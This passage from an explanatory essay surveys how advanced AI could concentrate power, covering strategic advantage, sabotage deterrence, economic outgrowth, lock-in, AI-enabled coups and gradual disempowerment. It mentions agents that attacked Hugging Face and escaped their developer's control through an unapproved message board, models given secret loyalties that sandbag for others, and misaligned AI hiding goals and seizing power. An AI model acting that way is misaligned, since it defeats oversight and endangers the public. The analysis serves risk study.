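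Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and then needed the rest of the year for trials, manufacturing and approval. A superintelligence might design a new military drone in an afternoon and face similar delays. If its factories made 10 drones a day and doubled their output every year, they would take ten years to reach 10,000 a day. A government in a hurry could skip some tests, and robots might build factories faster than people, but neither would eliminate the delay.

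Cyberattacks avoid most of this delay because they need no factories. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 did so within days, using existing computers. The ability to break into other people's systems is therefore what a lead in AI would provide most quickly. Such attacks could do enormous damage and might slow rival AI projects, but disabling people's systems is far less than governing those people.

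Christiano's argument for a gradual takeoff also counts against the second premise. He expects the world economy to double over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. That first doubling would mean growth of about 19 per cent a year, compared with about 3 per cent recently. Armies and companies everywhere would then already be using powerful AI when the first superintelligence appeared, so the leader would face rivals with only slightly older systems.

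Even gradual progress can cross a threshold, as in Yudkowsky's comparison with Fermi's reactor. Suppose, for example, that a rival has 100 nuclear warheads and the leader's missile defences have an independent 99 per cent chance of stopping each one. The chance of stopping all of them is only 37 per cent, so the leader still has good reason to fear an attack. If the defences improve to 99.99 per cent, that chance rises to 99 per cent, and the rival loses most of its power to deter.

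### Whether nuclear weapons would protect the rivals

Until a leader has defences like that, a poor country with nuclear submarines can destroy a rich country's cities. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, presumes that sufficiently strong AI could upend nuclear deterrence. To do this, it would have to find submarines at sea, stop missiles in flight, or disable the systems that launch them. Finding submarines and stopping missiles would take a lot of new equipment, which the leader would have to build without alarming anyone. Disabling the launch systems might take only software, but the attacker could never test the whole plan, and one surviving submarine might make the attack a disaster.

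Nuclear weapons therefore make a sudden conquest very risky, but they offer less protection against a rival that never attacks. Any government would find it hard to threaten nuclear war over the speed of another country's economic growth.

### Sabotage before the lead becomes decisive

Rivals might try to stop the project before it succeeds. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). A state that tries to dominate the world through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt, with anything from secret cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. They think the major powers are largely in this position already.

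AI Safety Newsletter's *Superintelligence Strategy* summarises why rivals would interfere with a state that is building a superintelligence. The state may undermine its rivals' security if it keeps control of the system, and everyone is in danger if it loses control. The threat of interference alone may persuade the state to stop.

MAIM takes its name from mutual assured destruction, under which neither side launches nuclear weapons because the other would retaliate. But a state would have to sabotage a rival's AI project while it can only guess what the project will become, whereas nuclear retaliation follows an unmistakable attack. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* criticises MAIM on these grounds. Foreign intelligence services can count data centres, but an intelligence explosion driven by software could run on chips that are already in place. The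 services would also have to judge models that a company hasn't released. Even OpenAI did not foresee the Hugging Face attack, and outsiders know far less about its systems.

A rival that acts on uncertain evidence will make mistakes. Suppose it considers an attack on a data centre a tenth as bad as being dominated. It should then attack whenever it thinks domination is more than 10 per cent likely. If it always attacked at that threshold, and its estimates were accurate, nine out of ten attacks would hit projects that would never have dominated anyone. Each of those attacks could start a war. Waiting for better evidence would reduce mistakes but increase the risk of acting too late.

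Sabotage also only delays the leader. If a saboteur three months behind set the leader back by six months, the saboteur would be three months ahead and would become the target itself. The threat of sabotage can hold both sides back only if each remains able to damage the other's projects. States that cannot sabotage anyone would have to rely on those that can.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply to critics that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into an advantage nobody could overcome. They think states should adopt measures to stabilize this situation. They are probably right about what states would want. Mowshowitz similarly expects governments in this position to consider preventive action, up to war. But the third premise requires a state to have both the motive to interfere and the information to do so at the right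 time, and having the motive doesn't provide the information.

### Growing richer than everyone else

A country might also dominate the world without threatening anyone. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, examines whether the country leading in AI could grow so much faster than others that it produced nearly all of the world's output.

A small difference in growth rates would be enough if it lasted. In the table, world output starts at 100. The leader starts with a quarter of it, as the United States has today, and grows by 30 per cent a year while everyone else grows by 10 per cent.

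| Year | Leader's output | Everyone else's output | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 75 | 25 per cent |
| 10 | 345 | 195 | 64 per cent |
| 20 | 4,751 | 505 | 90 per cent |
| 30 | 65,500 | 1,309 | 98 per cent |

After 30 years the other countries are 17 times as rich as they were, but they produce only 2 per cent of world output, even though the leader has taken nothing from them.

Davidson suggests that growth rates might differ like this because, once AI and robots can do all work, a country can use its output to make more of them. Growth may then become hyperbolic, with larger economies growing faster. If two economies of size 60 and 40 follow the same hyperbolic formula, and the larger one's growth curve becomes vertical after 20 years, its share of their combined output rises from 60 per cent to 67 per cent after 10 years and 92 per cent after 19. Davidson notes that most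 economists don't expect AI to speed up growth very much, and without that acceleration the argument fails.

Trade is the first difficulty. Countries that trade grow as a bloc, so if the United States, with 25 per cent of world output, tried to grow without trading partners, the other 75 per cent could outgrow it. The leader needs more than half of world output. Davidson thinks the United States could reach that share, because Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution. A 25 per cent share cannot rise eightfold, but an eightfold rise in American output relative to everyone else's would take the American share to 73 per cent. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output.

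No country makes everything it needs. The United States would have to rediscover much of what the Dutch company ASML knows before it could make advanced chips alone. Davidson thinks a determined leader might end trade anyway. If doing so cut every country's output to a third, a leader with more than half of the total would still have more than half. The leader could also reduce its dependence gradually, or threaten to end trade unless it gets better terms.

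He finds copying the most convincing objection. Japan and China grew quickly in the twentieth century partly by adopting technology that others had invented. The Chinese developer DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training methods. Buyers can take apart any chip or robot they obtain. American AI companies would also want to sell their systems abroad, because most of the world's workers and factories are there. If an American model showed workers in a German factory how to build better robots, the robots and much of the knowledge would then be in Germany.

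A commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, the LessWrong version of the piece, thinks copying would become harder once AI systems did the research. The commenter argues that no employees would know the secrets, no human spy could join the staff, and stopping the AI systems from leaking "won't be hard". The first two points are reasonable, but the third looks optimistic given how freely OpenAI's agents exchanged messages during the Hugging Face incident. Secrecy in the laboratory also wouldn't stop rivals from copying from the products that companies sell.

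Davidson concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a large, coordinated effort to stop others from copying it. He thinks the most likely version is an American-led bloc that tries to outgrow authoritarian states by extending its controls on chip exports. A small group that had seized power in one country might also try this.

Davidson considers it unlikely that a single company could do the same. A company with $1 trillion of factories, robots and other physical capital, and a nine-month lead over its rivals in AI, would have to double that capital every month to overtake the roughly $400 trillion that everyone else owns. He estimates that doubling would take about a year just after the arrival of AGI. At that rate the company would need almost nine years, even if everyone else stopped investing. He later judged the scenario more plausible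 for a company that had already been through a software intelligence explosion, since its AI might shorten the doubling time. But the government would have strong reasons to step in long before the company finished.

### Whether the leader would use its power

The fourth premise is about whether a country that could take control of the world would choose to. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, and it did not try to rule the world. But it had few bombs for much of that time and could not have expected an easy victory, so its restraint is weak evidence of what a country would do if it could win without losses. Davidson adds that many Americans would object to shutting friendly democracies out of the world economy, especially since this would make the United States poorer for a while.

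A leader could end up ruling the world without wanting to. Bostrom suggests that it could use its technology to stop others from catching up, particularly in fields that matter for its own security. A government might do this purely because it feared what a rival would do with a superintelligence. To enforce this, it would have to inspect every large data centre in the world and punish anyone who refused. It would then already meet much of Bostrom's definition of a singleton.

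The leader might also have to decide quickly. If its advisers expected rivals to have equally good systems in three months, waiting would mean giving up the advantage for good. A cautious government could still decline, but would have little time to consult its parliament or allies.

### Whether such control would last

Past regimes fell when their rulers died, their officials or soldiers turned against them, or foreign powers defeated them. Bostrom thinks a singleton might be "perpetually stable" if surveillance and other security technology let it suppress every internal challenge. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman develop this idea in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), which Forethought lists among Shulman's articles. They argue that AGI would make it technically possible to preserve a detailed set of goals without loss, and to build institutions that pursued those goals for millions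 or even trillions of years. In outline, the argument runs as follows:

1. Computers can store a description of the goals in many copies and correct errors by comparing them.
2. AI systems that pursue these goals do not age, and the institution can restart them from a stored copy if they begin to change.
3. These systems can do the work of officials, police and soldiers, so nobody inside the institution can rebel.
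4. If the institution has no serious rivals, nobody outside can overthrow it.

The first step is the strongest. Suppose an institution keeps 11 copies, each with a 1 per cent chance of an error every year, and repairs them once a year by majority vote. The chance that six or more develop errors in the same year is less than one in two billion. Over a million years, the chance of losing the original is about 1 in 2,300, and a few more copies would make it negligible.

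That calculation assumes that the copies fail independently. It also concerns only the text, which doesn't settle how to apply the goals to a new situation. The wording of the American right to bear arms has not changed since 1791, yet judges still disagree about what it means. A ruler could store copies of a trusted mind to decide new cases, but if every copy misread a case in the same way, comparing them would not reveal the error.

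The second step is even weaker because it requires developers to give AI systems exactly the goals they intend, which they cannot yet do reliably. If they made a mistake, the institution might be just as durable but preserve something its founders never wanted.

The fourth step assumes that somebody already controls the world or that the main powers have agreed to share control. An alliance might not hold together. Davidson imagines 100 people with equal shares of the economy. If 51 of them form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. He thinks a shared ideology or AI systems that made promises impossible to break could prevent this. A single government would face less risk of this kind, since it could stop part of its own economy from splitting off.

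A lead in wealth might also fade because others could catch up once the leader reached the limits of technology and stopped growing. Davidson suggests that the leader could prevent this by claiming resources in space while it was ahead. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth, so a country that captured most of the rest would keep its advantage even after everyone had the same technology. But if countries divided space in proportion to their economies, the leader's share would stay the same.

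Finnveden and colleagues argue that such permanence is possible, not that anyone would choose it. A democratic singleton could reserve the right to change its goals. The danger is greatest with a bad singleton because, without other states, the usual remedies would be missing. Bostrom points out that when a state fails today, other states may overtake it or intervene, its people can leave, and better ideas can reach it from abroad.

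### Worlds with several powers

A multipolar outcome, in which several powers hold advanced AI and none dominates, would keep those remedies. Cotton-Barratt and Ord, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, think a slow takeoff makes this outcome more likely, because developers would license their systems widely and competitors would have time to catch up. They expect a multipolar outcome to preserve something closer to today's balance of power, at least at first. It would also be less sensitive to the failure of any one AI system, including one that behaved well until it was strong enough to turn on its makers. They are not sure such outcomes are better overall.

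Their point about failures holds only if the other powers can contain the damage. Suppose each project has a 2 per cent chance of a serious accident. With ten separate projects, the chance of at least one accident is 18 per cent. If the other nine can contain the damage, the world is safer than it would be with one project that everyone depended on. But if a single accident could release a disease that killed most people, ten projects would be about nine times as dangerous as one.

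Bostrom mainly worries that independent powers may be unable to solve certain problems together. They might waste vast resources on an arms race even if they never fought. They might race to settle space and use up its resources in the process, as Robin Hanson's model predicts. Competition might also favour whatever spreads fastest over anything that people value. According to Mowshowitz, each competitor is under pressure to use superintelligence because anyone who holds back may lose once others use it.

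Peace between such powers would also have to last. If the chance of a catastrophic war were 1 per cent a year, the chance of at least one in a century would be 63 per cent. Treaties and inspections, which fall well short of a world government, could lower the yearly risk, as they did for nuclear weapons. Bostrom doubts that this will always be enough. One danger he lists for a world without a singleton is that a state, a small elite or one individual gains a decisive advantage and uses it to create its own. He thinks a singleton set up in advance could have shared the benefits more fairly.

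## How a few people could come to command many AI systems

Rulers have always depended on soldiers, officials and workers who could refuse to obey. If AI systems did these jobs and obeyed one person, that person could seize a country with hardly any human help. A balance of power between countries would not prevent this. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) warns that countries too evenly matched to defeat one another could each still use AI to repress their own people.

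### The check that AI could remove

The most detailed version of the argument is in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. It runs roughly as follows:

1. To take power and keep it, a leader needs many people to fight, govern and work.
2. Those people can refuse, resign, go on strike or warn others.
3. Sufficiently advanced AI systems and robots could do all of their jobs.
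4. Whoever builds or deploys these systems could make them obey one person or a small group.
5. That person or group would then need nobody else's cooperation.

In a military coup, officers use force or threats to replace the government. In an executive coup, a leader already in office removes the courts, the legislature and other checks one by one. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an interview with Daniel Filan, Davidson gives Venezuela as the clearest example of an executive coup. Military coups were common in the twentieth century but have been very rare in established democracies, where soldiers are loyal to the constitution and expect other soldiers to be loyal too.

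A government that takes power in a coup can still lose it if enough people stop cooperating. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that became so unpopular that it handed power back to a more democratic one. The soldiers had the weapons but couldn't run the country alone, though they might have been able to with enough capable AI systems.

Amodei, who heads Anthropic, similarly argues that existing dictatorships need people to carry out their orders, and that people often have "limits in how inhumane they are willing to be".

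Davidson thinks the big change comes when AI can replace people completely. In The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, a republished interview with Gus Docker of the Future of Life Institute podcast, he says that a leader whose officials merely use AI still has to rely on them. That is true, but the officials' ability to restrain the leader would weaken well before AI could replace them completely. If AI made each official ten times as productive, 1,000 officials could do the work of a ministry of 10,000. Those 1,000 could still refuse an order, but a leader would find it much easier to recruit 1,000 loyal people than 10,000.

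### Why a million agents are no safeguard

A million agents may seem safer than a single superintelligent mind, but they can all obey the same person.

Copies of one model may be a weaker check than the same number of people. Suppose an illegal order needs 1,000 people to carry it out, and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of refusing. The chance that they all obey is about 1 in 23,000. If the order instead goes to 1,000 copies of one model that all respond the same way, with a 1 per cent chance that they all refuse, the chance that they all obey is 99 per cent.

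This exaggerates the difference, because people influence one another and a single refusal rarely stops a coup. Davidson cites Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which argues that soldiers mostly want to be on the winning side. Plotters therefore try to convince everyone that the coup has already succeeded. Many soldiers may go along with a coup they dislike because they think everyone else supports it.

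Copying can also make refusal more reliable. If developers' training made the model always refuse such orders, every copy would refuse, and nobody could bribe or threaten some of them into obeying. An army of copies could therefore be much safer or much more dangerous than a human army, depending on how its developers trained it and who told them what to do.

Using many different models helps prevent a coup only if some of them act against it, because a system that just declines to take part may not be an obstacle. Davidson suggests that a plotter might succeed with 10 per cent of military AI systems if the other 90 per cent did nothing during the crisis. Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

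### The three risk factors

Forethought identifies three things that would make such a coup easier:

- AI systems have a **singular loyalty** if they openly put the orders of one leader, or a few, ahead of everything else.
- AI systems have a **secret loyalty** if they appear to serve an institution or the public but covertly serve someone else, as a spy does.
- A small group has **exclusive access** if it alone can use the AI systems that are most helpful for seizing power, such as those best at strategy, persuasion or cyberattacks.

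| | Who is best placed to use it | Does the state have to rely on AI first? | What might stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular loyalty | A head of state | Yes | Political opposition |
| Secret loyalty | An executive of a leading AI company | Yes | Discovery |
| Exclusive access | Company executives or senior officials | No | Other groups with equally good AI |

A head of state has little need to hide AI systems' loyalty, because open loyalty can look legitimate. A US president could argue that military AI should obey the commander-in-chief, as soldiers do. Davidson thinks this would go against the Constitution's intent, but he isn't confident that the text forbids it, since its framers never considered robot soldiers. During a war, the government might also be too rushed to settle the question.

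Even well-meaning developers may find it hard to write the right rules for AI systems. Forethought imagines military robots trained to follow both the law and the head of state, with no clear instruction about what to do when the two conflict. A later leader might exploit this gap, even if nobody involved in training the robots was planning a coup.

Secret loyalties suit company executives better, because their companies train the systems but have no authority over the army. In 2025 Forethought judged that it would be very difficult to give a prominent AI system a secret loyalty without anyone noticing. It could become easier once AI systems did most of the research, because fewer people would see how the company built its models. One generation of models could then pass its loyalty on to the next.

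Access to the best models could narrow to a few companies, and to fewer people within each. Rising costs may leave only a few companies able to build these models, and a government might merge those companies into a single project. Within a company, most employees might lose access to the most dangerous abilities for safety reasons, while executives could exempt themselves. Many researchers now need the best models to do their jobs, but they would no longer need that access if AI took over those jobs. Outsiders may also not know what models a company has, as with the unreleased model behind the Hugging Face attack.

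### How the factors reinforce each other

Each factor can help bring about the others. An executive whose AI researchers obey no one else could order them to make later models secretly loyal. A president with the best AI advisers could get better advice on winning support for loyal systems in government. Secretly loyal systems could do their best work for one person while underperforming for everyone else, which would give that person exclusive access to an ability that others thought they shared.

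A plotter may not need all three. Davidson thinks singular loyalty in the military could be enough by itself, and that a president wouldn't need a superhuman strategist to see how to use it. He is less sure that exclusive access would be enough, and thinks someone who had it would mainly use it to get loyal systems into the government and the army.

Of the factors, exclusive access depends most on the speed of AI progress, since faster progress makes a lead of a few months more valuable. Faster progress could also make secret loyalties easier to hide, because outside auditors might have to examine a company's newest models with much weaker AI of their own. Singular loyalty depends much less on speed, because a government could replace its officials with obedient AI systems over twenty years.

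However, fast progress would give the public less time to respond. Davidson expects the danger to appear and be resolved, one way or the other, within about four years. In the United States, that could happen between two presidential elections. Politicians would still worry about the next election, but voters might not get to judge what had happened until it was over.

The difficulty of controlling robots may delay this concentration of control. As Davidson acknowledges in the interview that The Cognitive Revolution republished, AI systems are much better at programming than at controlling robots, so researchers could lose their jobs to AI long before soldiers do. A company might therefore have superhuman software years before any army could do without people. If other states and the company's own government knew about the software, they would have that time to prepare.

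### How likely writers think it is

In the same interview, Davidson guesses that the United States has about a 10 per cent chance of an AI-enabled coup in the next 30 years. Without AI, he would put the chance of a coup at around 2 per cent. He also gave AXRP a 10 per cent figure, which he called "very made up".

His explanation shows how uncertain the estimate is. He thinks some of the conditions are likely, including that only a few companies will develop superintelligence and that their leaders will want more power. He is less sure that anyone would do something as extreme as planting a secret loyalty, or that it would work. He suggests a chance of about 40 per cent for each of these two steps, which makes 16 per cent for both. He adds that the total should perhaps be higher, because either a company or a head of state could attempt a coup. If each route had an independent 16 per cent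 chance, the chance of at least one coup would be 29 per cent, almost three times his estimate.

Davidson thinks an executive coup is more likely in China and Russia, whose leaders already have few checks on their power. A coup there might just make an existing dictatorship permanent.

Forethought considers the risk much higher if only one project develops the most advanced AI. That project might supply all the AI that designs a country's weapons, and perhaps nobody else could check it properly. But several competing companies don't remove the danger, because a head of state might be able to get loyal systems from all of them.

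*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* treats a coup as just one way for power to become concentrated. MacAskill and Moorhouse list four mechanisms:

- Automated armies and bureaucracies could make a dictator independent of supporters.
- Someone could take over an automated army or build a new one.
- Wealth could become concentrated among the people who own capital.
- Whoever is ahead could turn a temporary lead into a lasting one, for example by buying up scarce minerals or influencing regulation.

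The last two need not involve breaking the law. Suppose the richest 1 per cent own 40 per cent of a country's capital and earn 10 per cent of its wages. If wages make up 60 per cent of all income, this group receives 22 per cent of all income. If AI does most of the work and wages fall to 10 per cent of income, the group's share rises to 37 per cent, even if it owns no more of the country's capital. Everyone else would have less bargaining power, though this alone would not give anyone command of an army.

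Amodei ranks the Chinese Communist Party first among the actors he worries about because China combines advanced AI, an autocratic government and a large surveillance system. Democracies that are competitive in AI come second, non-democratic countries with large data centres third, and AI companies last. He says including AI companies is "somewhat awkward" because he runs one. He thinks they have the models, the expertise and millions of users, but lack the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state.

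Amodei has an interest in this ranking, because he wants to stop the sale of advanced chips to China and to supply AI to American defence and intelligence agencies, and both policies could benefit Anthropic. That doesn't make the ranking wrong, and Davidson also thinks that China is at high risk. Amodei's essay also calls for close scrutiny of AI companies, which he has less reason to want. But Forethought names the leaders of AI projects among the people most likely to stage a coup, alongside heads of state and military officials. Amodei's ranking differs partly because he also counts the entrenchment of existing dictatorships.

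UIC Law Library's *Navigating the Anthropic CEO’s Technological Adolescence* criticises Amodei for treating the commercial race as a force of nature rather than a choice that leaders like him make. He has spoken similarly about the concentration of power in AI companies. Fortune (2026) quotes him as "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with it and as saying it happened "almost overnight, almost by accident". Chance may have determined who ended up in charge, but it doesn't explain why their companies kept racing.

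### How this compares with AI takeover

In an AI takeover, misaligned AI systems, whose goals conflict with what people want, take control for themselves. This has a lot in common with a human coup. Both become easier when AI systems run armies and do AI research, and both may involve AI that hides its goals. In a coup, the hidden goal could be a secret loyalty, which somebody put there on purpose. Some measures, such as monitoring how companies use large amounts of computing power, would therefore help against both.

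Alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, would help prevent an AI takeover, but it wouldn't stop an operator from using those systems to do harm. Filan points out that a dictator would need an army of robots to be aligned too.

Failing to solve alignment wouldn't prevent human coups either. A leader who could see that an AI system was misaligned would probably not give it an army, but might give one to a system that only seemed obedient. Forethought suggests that a coup using such a system might succeed at first, and that the AI might then overthrow the new ruler. Davidson's estimate for an AI takeover is roughly the same 10 per cent as for a human coup, but adding the two figures would count this scenario twice.

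Filan hopes that the risk of an AI system having its own hidden goals would deter company executives from giving it a secret loyalty. An executive who had managed to do this would know that such systems can hide their goals, and might wonder whether this one was also hiding goals of its own. Even a 5 per cent chance of that might seem too high to an executive who already has a comfortable life.

Davidson doubts this. He thinks a company could have better tests than outside auditors and could be confident that its AI had learned to pass only the auditors' tests. He also expects companies to deploy powerful AI widely before they are sure it is safe, so they will already have accepted much of the risk. He concedes that someone planning a coup would want to spread the system faster than rivals spread theirs, so worries about misalignment might hold that person back.

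Filan's argument probably persuades cautious people, especially after OpenAI lost control of its agents in the Hugging Face incident. But people who attempt coups often risk prison or death, so a 5 per cent risk may not stop them.

Writers disagree about whether AI takeover or coups by people using AI deserve more attention. Davidson ranks AI takeover as slightly more important overall, but thinks additional work on preventing coups would do more good because fewer people are doing it. Nathan Labenz, who hosts The Cognitive Revolution, thinks people using AI to seize power is "almost strictly more likely, at least in the near term". MacAskill and Moorhouse say that leading experts see a substantial risk of AI takeover. They cite a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers, about half of whom gave at least a 10 per cent chance that human inability to control advanced AI would cause extinction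 or similarly severe disempowerment. I know of no comparable survey about coups, so there is little basis for saying which is more likely.

It is unclear whether rule by a human or by a misaligned AI would be worse. A human ruler would probably want other people to exist, whereas a misaligned AI might have no use for them. But a human ruler could be cruel, and loyal AI systems might keep that ruler in power indefinitely. Davidson thinks the number of rulers matters a great deal. In his view, ten would still be very bad, but better than one, because they would have different moral views and would have to compromise. He also thinks a lone ruler is more likely to be a psychopath.

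### Whether AI systems would refuse

Developers could train AI systems to reject orders that would help someone seize power illegally. Forethought recommends that AI systems follow the law and refuse to help anyone give an AI secret loyalties or get around a company's security. It said in 2025 that existing rules for AI behaviour were not designed to prevent coups.

Such rules would probably stop an openly illegal order, but they would be less reliable when the law was unclear. In a constitutional crisis, a president and a court may each claim to have the law on their side, and an AI system would have to choose between them. It might also fail to recognise a coup that consisted of many small steps, such as replacing officials, lobbying for new powers and buying robots, because each step can be legal.

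A leader could also change the rules a model follows. According to Forethought, employees at AI companies can use versions of models with few safety restrictions, so a refusal by the public version doesn't show what the company's own version would do. Training a model to refuse protects the public only if the people in charge can't easily train another that complies.

An AI system with ethical principles of its own could refuse even legal orders, as some soldiers and officials do. But Forethought expects that people may be reluctant to let weapons judge whether an order is legitimate, and that managers may reject extra ethical rules because they make AI less productive.

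Making AI systems too obedient to the law is also dangerous. Filan notes that the United States began when part of the British state broke away illegally, and worries that countries could become too stable. Davidson agrees that this is a difficult problem. If California illegally declared independence with broad public support, an automated army's design would already determine which side it took. He suggests that AI systems could predict how reasonable judges acting in good faith would rule. That would help with unclear laws, but not with laws that are clear and unjust.

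### Whether institutions would hand over enough

The argument requires AI systems to hold enough force that people can't take it back, but the state doesn't have to be completely automated. Davidson accepts that armies already worry about foreign spies and would check the systems they buy. They would also use hundreds of different AI systems in different kinds of equipment, and he thinks it might be very hard for one company to keep hidden control of all of them.

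This makes a corporate coup less plausible than simple stories about robot soldiers suggest. It is a weaker objection to a coup by a head of state, who may have the authority to decide how the whole system works. Competition also pushes armies to automate, because a country that kept relying on human soldiers might lose a war if robots fought better.

Partial automation could also do a lot of damage. Davidson thinks AI systems available in 2025 could already help a government watch its citizens and censor the internet. A leader who used them would still need human supporters, but could identify disloyal supporters sooner. This gradual path fits recent history better than a sudden robot coup, and it gives courts, voters and journalists more chances to resist.

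### Whether insiders would notice

Today, a company would struggle to keep a coup secret. Employees talk to their friends, move to rival companies and have access to internal tools. Davidson adds that a model's secret loyalty might be discovered years later, if someone kept an old copy and invented a better test. Its training records might also survive. An executive could not know what people would later find, so the risk of discovery might deter them from plotting for much of an intelligence explosion.

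Experimental evidence is limited. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) found that testers who did not know whom a small model secretly favoured failed to detect the loyalty, but checks of its training data flagged it. If larger models behave similarly, people with access to the training data will have a much better chance of finding secret loyalties than outsiders who can only question the model. Most of those people work for the company that built the model, and they may be among the first whose jobs AI takes over.

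It is easier to notice a head of state taking command of AI systems when it happens in the open. Newspapers could report that the new military AI obeys only the president, and officials could resign in protest, but the president could go ahead anyway. The outcome would then depend on whether anyone still had the power to stop the president.

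## Does spreading AI systems spread control

Giving everyone an AI agent would not necessarily give everyone control. A few companies might own the chips the agents run on, the model behind them or the website where they meet, and could use these to direct or stop the agents. Alternatively, nobody might be in control, because every owner kept handing decisions to their agents to keep up with everyone else. Dividing control among more people reduces the first danger but can make the second worse.

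### Where someone could command a dispersed system

Suppose a million people in a city each had an agent that shopped, negotiated and looked for work for them, and the agents made deals with each other with no central planner. A million people would nominally command this system, but every agent would depend on things its owner does not own.

| What the agents share | What its owner can do | What its owner cannot do with this alone |
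|---|---|---|
| Chip supply | Refuse to sell more chips | Stop agents that are already running |
| Data centres | Switch agents off or slow them down | Retrain them, without access to the model |
| Base model | Change how every agent behaves | Change copies that people have downloaded |
| Platform or protocol | Decide which agents meet and whose messages arrive | Control what agents do elsewhere |

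Control over chips works slowly. The countries that supply chips and chipmaking machines could hold up new deliveries, but existing chips would keep working.

The owner of a data centre can act within seconds, and few companies can afford to build the largest data centres. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026) reports that the four companies planned about $725 billion of capital spending in 2026, up from $410 billion in 2025. Some of that spending is not for AI.

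The base model gives the most precise control, and abuse of it may be hard to notice. Suppose half the agents in the city use one company's model, and the company trains it to favour a business partner whenever two offers are about equally good. If each agent makes 20 purchases a day and one of those is a near tie, the company redirects 500,000 purchases a day, while each owner sees at most one slightly odd choice.

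A shared model also makes failures harder to detect. Gradient Institute's *scaling sameness* warns that one malicious prompt or unusual situation can make all agents built on the same model fail at once. They then confidently reach the same wrong answer, and a supervisor sees several agents checking the work and agreeing.

Agents have to find each other, which gives some control to whoever runs the platforms where they meet. More than a million agents registered on Moltbook, and the operator of a site like that can ban an agent or hide its posts. A protocol, a shared set of rules for exchanging messages, doesn't need an owner. Nobody owns the rules of email, for example, although a few companies handle much of the world's mail. Agents may also leave the official platform, as OpenAI's agents did when they used an unapproved message board during the Hugging Face attack.

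Falling prices will weaken some of these chokepoints. Genewein and colleagues expect the work that today's AI can do to become a commodity that customers could buy from many interchangeable suppliers. If computing costs fall fourfold each year, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. But they expect contests such as cyber-defence to be an exception, because a cheap model is of little use against an opponent with the best one. The exception usually applies to people who seek power, since they are competing with others.

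So a system without a central mind can still have a central controller. Whether it does depends largely on how quickly users could switch to another model. If everyone in the city could switch to an equally good model within a day, a developer that abused its position would lose its customers. If switching took a year, or no other model were as good, the developer would have a great deal of power over people who thought they controlled their own agents.

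### How control could pass to no one

Competition between developers protects people against a single controller, but it doesn't guarantee that people stay in control. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that humanity could permanently lose its influence even if AI never improved suddenly and no AI system tried to seize power.

Kulveit and colleagues think economies and states serve people partly because people influence them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, but more because economies and states cannot work without people. For example, someone can buy coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want wages, and the customer has money because an employer needs the customer's work. In the United States, labour has received about 60 per cent of national income for more than a century, and consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending.

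States need people's taxes as well as their service as soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues compare a future state funded by taxes on AI companies to states funded by oil. A government with oil money has less need to keep its citizens educated, productive or content, and can use the money to buy the loyalty of the army and the elite.

Culture could change in a similar way. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot developed an emotional and sometimes hostile character called Sydney. Users wrote about it online, their posts became training data, and models from other companies now adopt the same character after a few lines of prompting. This did little harm, but it shows how a pattern can spread because AI systems reproduce it easily. If AI systems wrote and selected most of what people read, ideas could spread this way rather than because people liked them.

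Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay well off but lose influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. As an example of relative disempowerment, suppose households account for 70 per cent of all spending, and their spending grows by 3 per cent a year while all other spending, increasingly directed by AI, grows by 20 per cent. After 20 years households spend 1.8 times as much as before, but their share has fallen to 10 per cent. Businesses would then have much less reason to care what people want. Absolute disempowerment could follow if AI operations bid up the price of land and energy until people could no longer afford them.

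People might try to protect their position through politics, but the companies that gained from automation would have more money for lobbying and shaping public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop the process. They also don't think making each AI system do what its developer intends would help enough, because many of the pressures come from competition between people.

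### Critch's stories of failure without a culprit

The AI researcher Andrew Critch tells several stories of this kind in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. Humanity dies out in all of them, and no single person, company or AI system is responsible.

In the main story, the "production web", software companies sell a tool that helps managers make profitable decisions. It works so well that it replaces most managers, and companies that don't use it fall behind. Automated companies in mining, construction and manufacturing begin to trade mostly with each other, and their dealings become too fast for banks and regulators to follow. People get cheap goods and struggle to prove in court that anyone has harmed them. By the time people realise that the companies' aims conflict with their survival, they depend on the companies too much to stop them. The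 companies eventually use up things that people need but machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water.

Critch then changes the details of the story, but the ending stays the same. In one version, AI replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks automate and keep up, and governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the companies and strict countries have to relax theirs. Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that continues regardless of who carries out each step. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up. Persuading the whole group to go elsewhere may be easier than stopping one member.

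The same reasoning applies to war. In Critch's "flash war", two countries use AI to monitor each other's weapons, and both promise overwhelming retaliation. One system malfunctions and reports an attack that isn't happening. Everyone dies in both versions of the story, one with automatic retaliation and one in which officials decide. The officials don't prevent the war because their only information comes from the faulty system.

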